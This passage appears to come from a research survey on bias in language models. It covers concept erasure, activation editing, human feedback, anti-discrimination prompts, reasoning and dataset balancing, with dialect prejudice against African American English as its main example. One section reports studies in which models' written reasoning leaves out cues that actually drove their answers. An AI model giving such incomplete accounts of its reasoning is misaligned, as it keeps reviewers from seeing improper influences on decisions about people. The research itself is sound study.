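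Connotation is harder to remove because loaded words imply different things. "Insists" casts doubt on a claim, "stingy" condemns a person and "implored" puts someone in a weak position. Rashkin and colleagues used nine entries to describe what a verb implies, and their annotators often disagreed about them. A developer could collect pairs such as "refused" and "declined" and compute the average difference, but this would capture only what the pairs have in common, perhaps hostility. Removing it might not affect the doubt in "insists". The developer would also have to think of each kind of loaded wording in advance, and any kind they missed would probably go unnoticed.

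### Does a cleaner representation change decisions?

Researchers used to treat bias in embeddings as a guide to bias in the systems built on them. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, Straw and Callison-Burch (2020) found biased links between psychiatric terms and demographic groups in two sets of embeddings that developers had used in mental health tools. Whether such links affect patients depends on how much of the bias carries over into a tool's output.

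In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared scores on the Word Embedding Association Test with bias in applications, across hundreds of models. The two rose together only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was absent or negative. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisits an earlier study that had found a strong correlation when it measured internal bias on the same dataset as the application. The correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when internal bias was measured on a different dataset.

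Part of the mismatch came from comparing different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with word lists drawn from the applications themselves. This time the correlation was moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but there was still little or none for detecting hate speech. Even for pronouns, when the association score was zero, performance still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

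A debiasing technique can also lower a model's bias score by damaging its general language ability. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021), Meade and colleagues tested five techniques and found that they tended to make models worse at predicting text. Such models may show weaker stereotypes only because they pick up fewer patterns of any kind.

These studies used embeddings and models that are now obsolete, but a gap between association and decision remains in newer models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent models on Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. When the prompt required the models to divide 100 points between levels of social status, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones. The models then scored applicants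 for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with only the surname changed. Five of the eight, including Gemini, gave the two kinds of surname scores within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other. The results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise to tell.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.2, but eight models are too few to rule out a real link. The applications also contained clear evidence on four criteria, so the surname had less influence than it would have had in a vague or borderline case.

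These correlations compare one model, or one measurement, with another. Belrose and colleagues instead tested what happens when someone removes a concept from a particular model. They used a classifier that predicted people's professions from their short biographies, which BERT, an older language model, had converted into vectors. They then measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier got the profession right. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, reversing most of the reduction.

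The rebound is possible because LEACE equalizes the averages for all men and all women, but not for male and female nurses. A retrained classifier can learn to use the differences that remain within each profession.

### Editing a model while it runs

The best results so far come from editing a language model's activations as it reads. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real résumés from IT job applicants, changing only the cues to race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the gaps in interview rates were small. Adding realistic details, such as a description of Meta's company culture, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

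To remove them, Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing on four open models. They computed a race direction and a gender direction at each layer from the average activations for different groups, using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. As the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to a neutral point along each direction u:

v′ = v − ((v · u) − b)u

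The target b is the midpoint between the two groups' average activations along the race direction. If those averages are 2 and 6, b is 4, so an activation at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. Setting all activations along this direction to zero would also hide the difference, but it could put the model in a state it rarely or never reaches in normal use. When Karvonen and Marks tried this, the Gemma 3 models stopped giving valid answers.

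The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It also worked when the résumés gave no group or personal name but listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Emory. This bias is covert because the college acts as a proxy for race, and the researchers had computed the race direction without using colleges. Scores on a broad knowledge test, used to measure general ability, fell by between 0.1 and 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

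This success is the strongest evidence against the pessimistic reading of Gonen and Goldberg, who showed that a new classifier could be trained to find the leftover gender information. Karvonen and Marks only needed to keep race from influencing the rest of the same model, which had learned to use the original activations and was not retrained after the edit. An edit can therefore fix the decision even when plenty of the information is still recoverable. The retraining result from Belrose and colleagues suggests that this protection could weaken if a company trained the edited model further, so the company would have to test the model again.

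The edit doesn't always work. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan erased race information from two smaller models but cut bias by only about half, and the method worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women, and most of their prompts had no detailed job description. An employer who uses a closed model can't apply the edit unless the developer offers it.

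For dialect, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a more limited success. The researchers gave six models the opening of a tweet in AAE and a choice between an AAE and an SAE continuation. Most of the models preferred the SAE one. Adding the AAE direction to four layers of each model, a technique called activation steering, raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. Choices after SAE openings changed by less than 3 points. Native speakers who compared the steered and original continuations blind judged the steered one a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the original 10%.

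Steering also made the models more consistent when they labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, but the best models still gave the AAE and SAE versions the same label only 86% of the time. The researchers did not test whether steering stops a model from associating AAE speakers with laziness or crime. It might strengthen that association, since it pushes the model's activations further towards AAE. For judgements about people, moving the activations for both dialects to a midpoint seems more promising, and matched guise probing would show whether it worked.

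### What else the edit removes

Race should make no difference to a hiring decision, so a successful edit removes nothing the employer needs. Dialect and connotation are harder to separate from meaning. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with a classifier that labelled tweets happy or sad. They varied the share of happy tweets written in AAE, with the reverse mix among sad tweets, and measured how much the classifier's success rate differed between the dialects.

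| AAE share of happy tweets | Accuracy: before, after erasure | Gap between dialects: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81, 0.66 | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.45, 0.15 |

Erasure reduced the gap most where dialect and mood were most closely linked, but it also reduced accuracy a lot there. Some of that accuracy wasn't worth keeping because it came from using dialect to guess mood. In the last row, a classifier could be right 80% of the time just by labeling every AAE tweet happy and every SAE tweet sad. But the accuracy after erasure, 0.67, is also well below the 0.76 that the classifier achieved when dialect gave no clue to mood, so erasure probably removed some real information about mood too.

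He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable for linear methods. Their main example uses chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. Suppose a hospital wants to share data that reveals the diagnosis but not the tube. If it erases all linear information about tubes across the whole dataset, either the linear information about the diagnosis is lost too, or tubes remain detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In their experiments, LEACE left tubes detectable in this way and also made the diagnosis harder to predict. Equalizing the averages separately for each diagnosis recovered most of that loss, though the diagnosis itself still partly predicts who has a tube.

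The proof applies to vectors of any kind, including those that represent text. In the tenant's complaint "The heat be going off at night", the habitual "be" marks the dialect and is also the only sign that the fault keeps recurring. Editing the sentence's vector to make it indistinguishable from that of its nearest SAE wording could remove that information.

Connotation is often hard to remove because the same word also conveys a fact. If a developer erased the difference between "refused" and "did not receive" to remove the blame from a medical record, the record would also lose the fact that the patient said no. To remove only the blame, the developer would need examples where the fact stays the same and the blame varies, such as records that use harsher or milder words for patients who all said no.

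## Human feedback, instructions and step-by-step reasoning

Editing a model's activations requires access to its internals, and someone has to identify the bias in advance. Developers more often train the model on people's ratings of its answers, instruct it not to discriminate, or have it reason before it answers.

### What a rating can correct

Suppose a housing company uses a model to score tenants' reliability out of 10, and the model gives a tenant a 7 for a complaint written in SAE but a 6 for the same complaint in AAE. A rater who sees only one of the complaints has no reason to object to its score, as with the man who "insists", but would notice a statement that Black tenants are unreliable. We therefore expect human feedback to reduce prejudiced statements more than unstated associations.

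The mathematics of the training has the same limitation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves it at 73%, so only the gap between two answers to the same prompt matters. The formula does not compare the answers that different tenants get. A model could still learn equal treatment indirectly if the data contained many requests in both dialects and raters preferred the same answers for both. But Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally.

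Feedback training may also work less well in AAE. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict raters' choices, and use its scores to train the chatbot. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after using fixed rules to rewrite the prompts and answers in AAE. On average, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model preferred a refusal in SAE but an answer that gave out a PIN in AAE.

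All 17 reward models also scored SAE answers higher than AAE ones, even when the question was in AAE. Awkward rewriting may explain part of this, since AAE speakers rated text produced by one set of the rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored the AAE versions higher, six scored the SAE versions higher and two showed no significant difference.

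### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

To test how human feedback affects dialect prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They measured stereotype strength as before. They also measured favourability, which is the average rating (from −2 to 2) of the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans or with AAE.

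| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes: strength | 0.135 | −0.119 | yes |
| Overt stereotypes: favourability | 0.221 | 1.047 | yes |
| Covert stereotypes: strength | 0.153 | 0.187 | no |
| Covert stereotypes: favourability | −1.146 | −1.029 | no |

With human feedback, the stereotypes became weaker and more favourable when the prompt named race, but neither their strength nor their favourability changed significantly when it contained only dialect. The paper's discussion describes models with human feedback as having stronger covert prejudice. The comparison doesn't establish this, but it doesn't rule out an effect either. The test used nine prompts per model, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in covert strength runs from −0.02 to 0.09, so the covert stereotypes could have weakened slightly or strengthened by more than half.

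Both models are very old, and comparing only one pair of models can't isolate the cause. OpenAI also changed the pretraining between them, so human feedback wasn't the only difference.

Hofmann and colleagues found a similar split when they grouped models by size, with larger models showing less overt but more covert prejudice. However, the largest size class contained only GPT-3.5, which was also the only model in that comparison trained with human feedback, so its low overt prejudice could come from its size or from the feedback.

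Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, avoided this problem by comparing Llama models of different sizes before any feedback training. They had each model fill the blanks in sentences such as "___ is good as ___ is bad" from a shuffled list of names or words, five from each of two groups. They also asked whether it agreed with stereotyped sentences that named the groups. As the models got larger, agreement fell and stereotyped completions became more common. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, agreed with only 3% of the stereotyped sentences but completed about 72% of the fill-in sentences in the stereotyped way.

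Part of that rise may come from better comprehension. A model that picks two of the ten words at random matches the stereotype 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), because it often picks two words from the same group. A model that recognises the contrast in the sentence picks one word from each group, so it matches the stereotype 50% of the time even without any bias. Comprehension can't explain a score of 72%, but it could explain much of the increase from smaller models to larger ones.

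### The same model before and after training

Zhao and colleagues also trained two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on ratings of which answers were less harmful, and tested them every 100 training steps. The models' agreement with stereotypes fell almost to zero, but their stereotyped completions stayed within a stable range.

*Aligning to What?* (2025) tests dialect directly. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B on people's preferences. For two versions, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 examples into AAE, then trained on either the translations alone or a mixture of translations and originals. In almost every model studied, the jobs more strongly associated with AAE were still less prestigious when the AAE and SAE texts differed in meaning. The mixture is close to the indirect lesson in equal treatment described above, but its requests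 were for general help, so models could learn little from it about judging the person who wrote them.

Kondapally and colleagues trained on judgements of the tweets themselves. They took the ratings that Llama 3.1 8B had given to SAE tweets and trained the model to give the same ratings to the AAE versions. Kondapally and colleagues report smaller gaps for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, and inconsistent results when it rated them side by side. (The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section lists them among those that got worse.)

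*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that training increases an association. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after Meta's full post-training, which includes human feedback. Agreement with statements linking "black" to negative traits, guilt or weapons fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to pair "black" and "white" with such words, the share of pairings that were biased against "black" rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

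The result reversed when the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, with the trained model making the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time. When the prompt stated that "black" and "white" were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no explanation. The model therefore seems to have treated the words as colours even when the prompt didn't explain them.

Sun and colleagues checked this in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a word referred to race or colour. Before post-training, the activations barely favoured either answer, but afterwards they favoured "color". The researchers suggest that the model holds back stereotypes only when it represents the words as racial.

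They then fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" meant race. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. The fine-tuning reduced the bias by making race more prominent in the model's representations, which is the opposite of erasure.

The experiment shows that safeguards can depend on whether a model recognises race, but not that post-training made the model more prejudiced against Black people. Linking the colour black with bad things is common in English, and the test with names showed no bias against Black people. The 64.1% score before post-training may also be too low, because a model not trained to follow instructions is likely to answer more randomly, which pulls the score towards 50%.

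### Untouched, suppressed or made worse

The claim that human feedback "hides" bias could mean that feedback leaves a model's biased associations unchanged, suppresses them only in some contexts, or strengthens them while making the model's explicit statements less biased. The evidence differs between dialect and named groups.

Ordinary feedback training appears to leave dialect prejudice untouched. Neither the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 nor the job results in *Aligning to What?* clearly show that it reduces the prejudice. But the evidence is thin, and a moderate change in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

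For race, suppression in some contexts is a better explanation. Sun and colleagues' model avoided the stereotype when given names but not when given ambiguous words. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to choose a group to fit a description. The models refused 13.6% of negative descriptions about race but only 3.4% of positive ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model that refuses to choose which caste was "polluted" but readily chooses Brahmins as "pure" still conveys much of the same ranking.

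That study has weaknesses. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company, and they didn't test the models before safety training. In one prompt, they ask who "was considered pure and sacred", and "Brahmin" is a correct answer about a traditional belief. They also conclude that models resist stereotypes in open decisions and reproduce them in indirect tasks, but their averages don't show this. The models refused open decisions more often, which is evidence of suppression, but when they answered, they chose the stereotyped option in 98% of open decisions and 81.5% of sentence completions.

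The claim that human feedback made bias worse has the least support. It rests mainly on the colour words in Sun and colleagues' test and on comparisons between models of different sizes, which don't test human feedback.

### Instructions not to discriminate

Instructions in a prompt can reduce discrimination without retraining the model. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, using Anthropic's Claude 2 and 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Differences in the model's decisions by age, race and gender shrank considerably when the prompt included a statement that discrimination was illegal or an instruction to ignore demographic information.

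In newer work, Karvonen and Marks found that simple warnings were no longer enough in hiring tests once the prompts included realistic details. An employer therefore can't assume that a warning that worked in a short test will work in the full prompt.

Instructions are also harder to apply to covert bias, because the model must be able to identify what the instruction refers to. "Ignore the applicant's race" is clear when the application states a race. If the only cue is a habitual "be", the model must first connect the grammar with race and then work out how it would have judged the same message in SAE.

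Kondapally and colleagues told models to rate SAE and AAE fairly. This reduced bias when the models compared tweets side by side, and for several traits when they rated tweets separately. In some cases it worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the wording of the prompt and from run to run. The user must also know which dialect to mention, and naming a dialect can increase bias in side-by-side comparisons.

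Another approach is to have one model draft an answer and another criticise and revise it. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) notes that this has outperformed a single model in some settings but can shift bias instead of removing it. Like a human rater, a critic model given one draft about one person can't tell how the first model would have treated somebody else.

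### Reasoning before answering

Apsel and Jones tested whether reasoning before answering reduces implicit associations. They gave Bai and colleagues' Word Association Test to four pairs of models or settings, with reasoning used by only one in each pair. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times per condition. A score of 0 is neutral and 1 is completely stereotyped.

| Without reasoning, with reasoning | Average score: without, with |
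|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.413, 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off and on | 0.589, 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 0.519, 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary and step-by-step prompt | 0.462, 0.461 |
| All together | 0.488, 0.299 |

The falls for GPT and Claude were statistically significant, and those for Gemini and Llama were not. Across all the models, reasoning significantly reduced 10 of the 15 associations. These are some of the averages:

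| Stereotype | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Race and guilt | 0.990 | 0.560 |
| Gender and career | 0.826 | 0.352 |
| Gender and power | 0.678 | 0.298 |
| Islam, good and bad words | 0.339 | 0.042 |
| Mental illness and danger | 0.373 | 0.050 |
| Disability, good and bad words | 0.974 | 0.710 |
| Age, good and bad words | 0.792 | 0.667 |
| Skin tone, good and bad words | 0.993 | 0.991 |

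Reasoning helped most with well-known stereotypes about race and guilt or about gender and careers. It made no difference for the words "dark" and "light", which have many meanings unrelated to people. The average for age combines opposite results. The score fell from 0.868 to 0.104 in Gemini but was higher in o3 (0.752) than in GPT-4.1 (0.467).

The comparisons aren't equally informative. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference in their scores. The Llama prompt asked for step-by-step thinking but no additional text, which left the model no room to write the steps. Its unchanged score is therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

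Claude provides the best evidence of a reduction, because Apsel and Jones could turn reasoning on and off in the same model. But the average exaggerates the improvement, because some associations reversed with reasoning, and their negative scores cancel out positive ones. The association between gender and power, for example, went from 0.703 to −0.247. If we ignore direction, Claude's average distance from neutral still fell substantially, from about 0.61 to 0.32.

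To check whether reasoning weakens all word associations, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause" and "restore", whose bad or good associations have nothing to do with social groups. Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations. They suggest that reasoning may bring out values that models learned in training, which would affect social stereotypes but not ordinary connotations. If so, reasoning is unlikely to help much with a loaded word such as "insists" unless the model recognises that the word is unfair.

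Lower scores on a word test don't guarantee fairer decisions, because a reasoning model may recognise the test and balance its answers. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction in bias from step-by-step reasoning, and Apsel and Jones cite two studies in which reasoning increased bias on more direct measures. Apsel and Jones's own tests contained group labels, names or other words about the groups, so they don't show whether reasoning reduces dialect prejudice.

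### Reasoning that omits the cause

A model's written reasoning may not show whether it used an improper cue. The model generates the reasoning by the same process of prediction as the answer, and nothing in that process requires it to mention everything that affected the outcome. A cue can also influence the reasoning itself. For example, a model might describe a tenant's complaint written in AAE as "vague", then give it a low score for vagueness, without ever mentioning dialect.

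In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. In questions about people from different groups, the models used the same weak evidence inconsistently, in ways that supported stereotyped answers.

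Later reasoning models still leave out of their written reasoning some of what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into prompts and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Karvonen and Marks found the same kind of omission in hiring, where the models' decisions differed by race and gender but their written reasoning showed no sign of it.

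An explanation that mentions race or dialect can therefore alert a reviewer to a problem, but one that mentions neither doesn't rule a problem out. Lee and Lai's count of reasoning tokens doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning, but it doesn't measure decisions. To find out whether dialect changed a tenant's score, the housing company would have to run the complaint in both dialects and compare the scores.

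## Balanced datasets: why equal counts do not give equal meanings

If models learn their associations from text, one remedy is to balance the dataset by adding, removing or rewriting examples until two groups appear in it equally. But "equally" can mean several things, so a dataset can be equal in one way and badly skewed in another.

### Texts, labels and contexts

A developer can balance the number of texts for each group, the labels on those texts, or the contexts in which each group appears. This invented dataset is perfectly balanced in the first two ways:

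| | AAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| All texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Labelled positive | 500 | 500 |
| Labelled negative | 500 | 500 |
| Song lyrics | 600 | 100 |
| Social media posts | 350 | 300 |
| Work emails | 50 | 600 |

Work emails make up 60% of the SAE texts but only 5% of the AAE ones. A model trained on this dataset would learn that words such as "invoice" and "deadline" rarely follow text in AAE. If an employer asked it to suggest a job for an AAE speaker, it might avoid suggesting office jobs, even though the AAE texts are no more negative than the SAE ones.

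The developer could balance these three contexts too, but the table has no row for whether an email is about warehouse shifts or a contract. Developers can only balance categories that someone has thought of and labelled.

### A test with photographs

The best-known demonstration of this problem uses images. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models on two collections of photographs of people: COCO, which labels the objects in each picture, and imSitu, which labels the activity. They then trained a second program, the attacker, to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman without seeing the picture. The attacker's success rate is called dataset leakage when it sees the correct labels and model leakage when it sees the model's predictions. Random guessing would give 50%.

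A model's mistakes can obscure clues to gender, so the researchers also flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's predictions. They defined bias amplification as model leakage minus the leakage from these altered labels. Finally, they discarded pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women, and repeated the test.

| Training pictures | Dataset leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification |
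|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72% | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 |

Balancing removed most of the clues to gender from the labels, but many remained in the models' predictions. Wang and colleagues think that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, a dataset may have equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children may often appear in the cooking pictures and, across the whole dataset, more often with women than with men. A model can learn to associate children with cooking and so predict "cooking" too often for women.

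The amplification figures make balancing look slightly worse than it was. In COCO, model leakage fell by about 7 points after balancing. Part of the amplification may also come from the attacker having received yes-or-no labels from the dataset but numerical scores, which contain more information, from the model. Balancing also worked well alongside another method, training the model to hide gender from an attacker. With that training, amplification in COCO fell to 4.57 with the original pictures and 2.51 with the balanced ones. But balancing left only 6,156 of COCO's 22,826 training pictures, and the models became much less accurate.

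The argument about unlabelled features also applies to text, probably more strongly, because topic, slang, spelling and length can all vary with dialect. The figures and the method don't carry over. COCO has 80 object labels to balance, whereas a language model predicts words, so every word is in effect a label. Balancing them would mean making AAE and SAE texts use every word equally often, which would remove much of the difference between the dialects.

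*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that too little balancing leaves accidental correlations in a dataset, while too much discards meaningful information. For example, if a developer balanced medical records until "refused" was as common for patients who accepted treatment as for those who declined it, a model could not use the word alone to distinguish the two groups.

### Swapping "he" for "she"

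For gender, developers can balance many contexts at once without listing them. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes counterfactual data augmentation, which copies sentences with the gendered words swapped and trains on both versions. The simplest form swaps words using a list of pairs, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen", an example from *It's All in the Name* (2019). The rest of the sentence then appears equally often with both words.

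Simply swapping gendered words causes errors. "Her" sometimes has to become "him" and sometimes "his". *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example "he has hot flashes because of menopause". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) explains that in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, changing one noun can also require changing the verbs and adjectives around it.

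Still, the method can work. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested it on BabyLMs, small models that are cheap to train from scratch. Adding the swapped sentences made the training text about 59% longer and prevented the steady growth in gender bias that otherwise occurred. The models learned some features of language more slowly but nearly caught up. Duplicating the same number of random sentences instead reduced bias only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from the swaps, not the extra text.

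Dialect has no equivalent list of word pairs. "They are late" could become "they late" or the habitual "they be late" in AAE, and the SAE sentence doesn't determine which is right. A writer also has to choose how many other AAE features to use, so one SAE sentence can have many AAE versions.

Swapping the group a sentence describes can change who gets a loaded word but can't make the word neutral. Adding a copy of "the stingy old man" that reads "the stingy young man" would weaken the link between age and stinginess, but "stingy" would still be an insult. Replacing a loaded word with a milder one can also remove facts, as with "refused".

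### Counting the combinations

A developer might try to balance a dataset across individual dialect features. The eight AAE features that Hofmann and colleagues tested separately can each be present or absent, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. With ten topics and three levels of formality, that becomes 7,680 kinds of text, and 100 examples of each would require 768,000 texts.

Eight features is a short list compared with the 37 in *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication* (Lee, Chang and Yang, 2025). Those 37 can combine in about 137 billion ways. One 100-token text for each combination would take 13.7 trillion tokens, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

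A developer may not need every combination. If each feature affects a model's judgement independently, balancing one feature at a time may be enough. Eight features form only 28 pairs, so a developer could also check every pair.

Many combinations of dialect features are also rare in practice. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), a linguist checked 100 excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers for five features. Thirty-seven excerpts had none, and only 22 had more than one. To get equal counts of every combination, a developer would need text that few people would write. Dialect also varies naturally with topic, which is one reason *Artificial Impressions* (2025) used real tweets instead of artificial pairs. Separating dialect from topic makes a dataset better balanced but less like real writing.

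### How cleaning removes dialect

Developers usually remove offensive material from web text before training, which can make a dataset less balanced. Some use toxicity classifiers, which learn from people's labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In one, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled AAE, the more likely raters were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). A classifier trained on those labels flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English.

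The correlation alone doesn't prove that the raters were biased, because the AAE tweets could have contained more insults. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which different people rated the same tweets. Without information about dialect, raters said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. When the instructions identified the dialect and asked raters to consider it, the figure fell to 33.1%. Some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the fall suggests that many of the original labels depended on unfamiliarity with AAE.

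Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same kind of bias in all five datasets they tested. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, still found bias against AAE expressions in most of the scoring tools they tried.

A cruder filter deletes any page that contains a banned word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied its effect on C4, a collection of web pages from 2019 that Google used to train T5. The filter removed 42% of the documents classified as AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of the deleted documents were in largely sexual categories, and others dealt with medicine, science or law.

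*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is a newer audit of 12 collections of training text and 16 automated filters. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove AAE than White-aligned English. But filters are only part of the problem, because AAE was already very rare in C4 before the banned-word filter reduced its share of documents from about 0.11% to 0.07%.

Even these figures are probably too high. Both audits identified AAE with a classifier built from tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers to check a sample from C4, and the speakers found no recognisable AAE in most of the texts. Many of these were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They also judged that, of the AAE texts left after filtering, about a quarter reinforced stereotypes,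 although they rarely agreed on which ones.

Developers may be able to filter less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered web text gave better results than filtered versions once the model was large enough and trained for long enough, though the experiment used a pool of only about 670 million tokens. The filter for the German phone model in *From Data to Device* (2026) is less strict than C4's. It uses the same list of banned words but drops a text only if the proportion of listed words is too high. Weaker filters would keep more AAE, but also more of the parodies and stereotypes. Deas and colleagues found that C4's filter removed many such texts.

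### Synthetic dialect

If AAE makes up 0.1% of a dataset, discarding SAE until the two are equal would leave 0.2% of the original. Having a language model write more AAE would avoid that loss, but the model learned AAE from the same skewed data. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) describes a similar problem. The translation systems it used to produce balanced examples were themselves gender-biased, which made the examples too poor to use.

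Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 play patients in six medical cases, with 36 answers for each kind of prompt. The models used no AAE features when the prompt gave only the case. A second prompt asked for features "common to the way many African Americans speak English", and a third gave the list of 37 features without mentioning race. GPT-4 used 68 spellings that imitate pronunciation, such as "feelin'", when the prompt mentioned African Americans, and 32 when it gave only the list. Llama used 245 and 200 respectively, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Words such as "finna" rarely appeared.

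The researchers conclude that the models overproduce stereotyped features. But they compared prompts with each other and not with real patients, so their data can't show how much pronunciation spelling would be realistic.

Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared three models with people. They asked the models for life stories in the voice of African American interviewees and counted grammatical features in these stories and in real interviews. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contain each feature.

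| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple negatives ("I don't never have no problems") | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 254 | 159 | 1 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Gemma and Llama used "ain't" two to three times as often as people did, while all three models underused multiple negatives and habitual "be". These counts are rough, because even a detector that classifies 99% of sentences correctly can be unreliable for a feature found in 0.3% of them. Even so, the models overused some features and underused others, and the mix varied by model.

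The content was skewed too. In the ten stories per model that the researchers read closely, they often found absent fathers, gangs, and escape through basketball or the army. Adding such stories to a dataset would even out the number of AAE and SAE texts but make the contexts more stereotyped.

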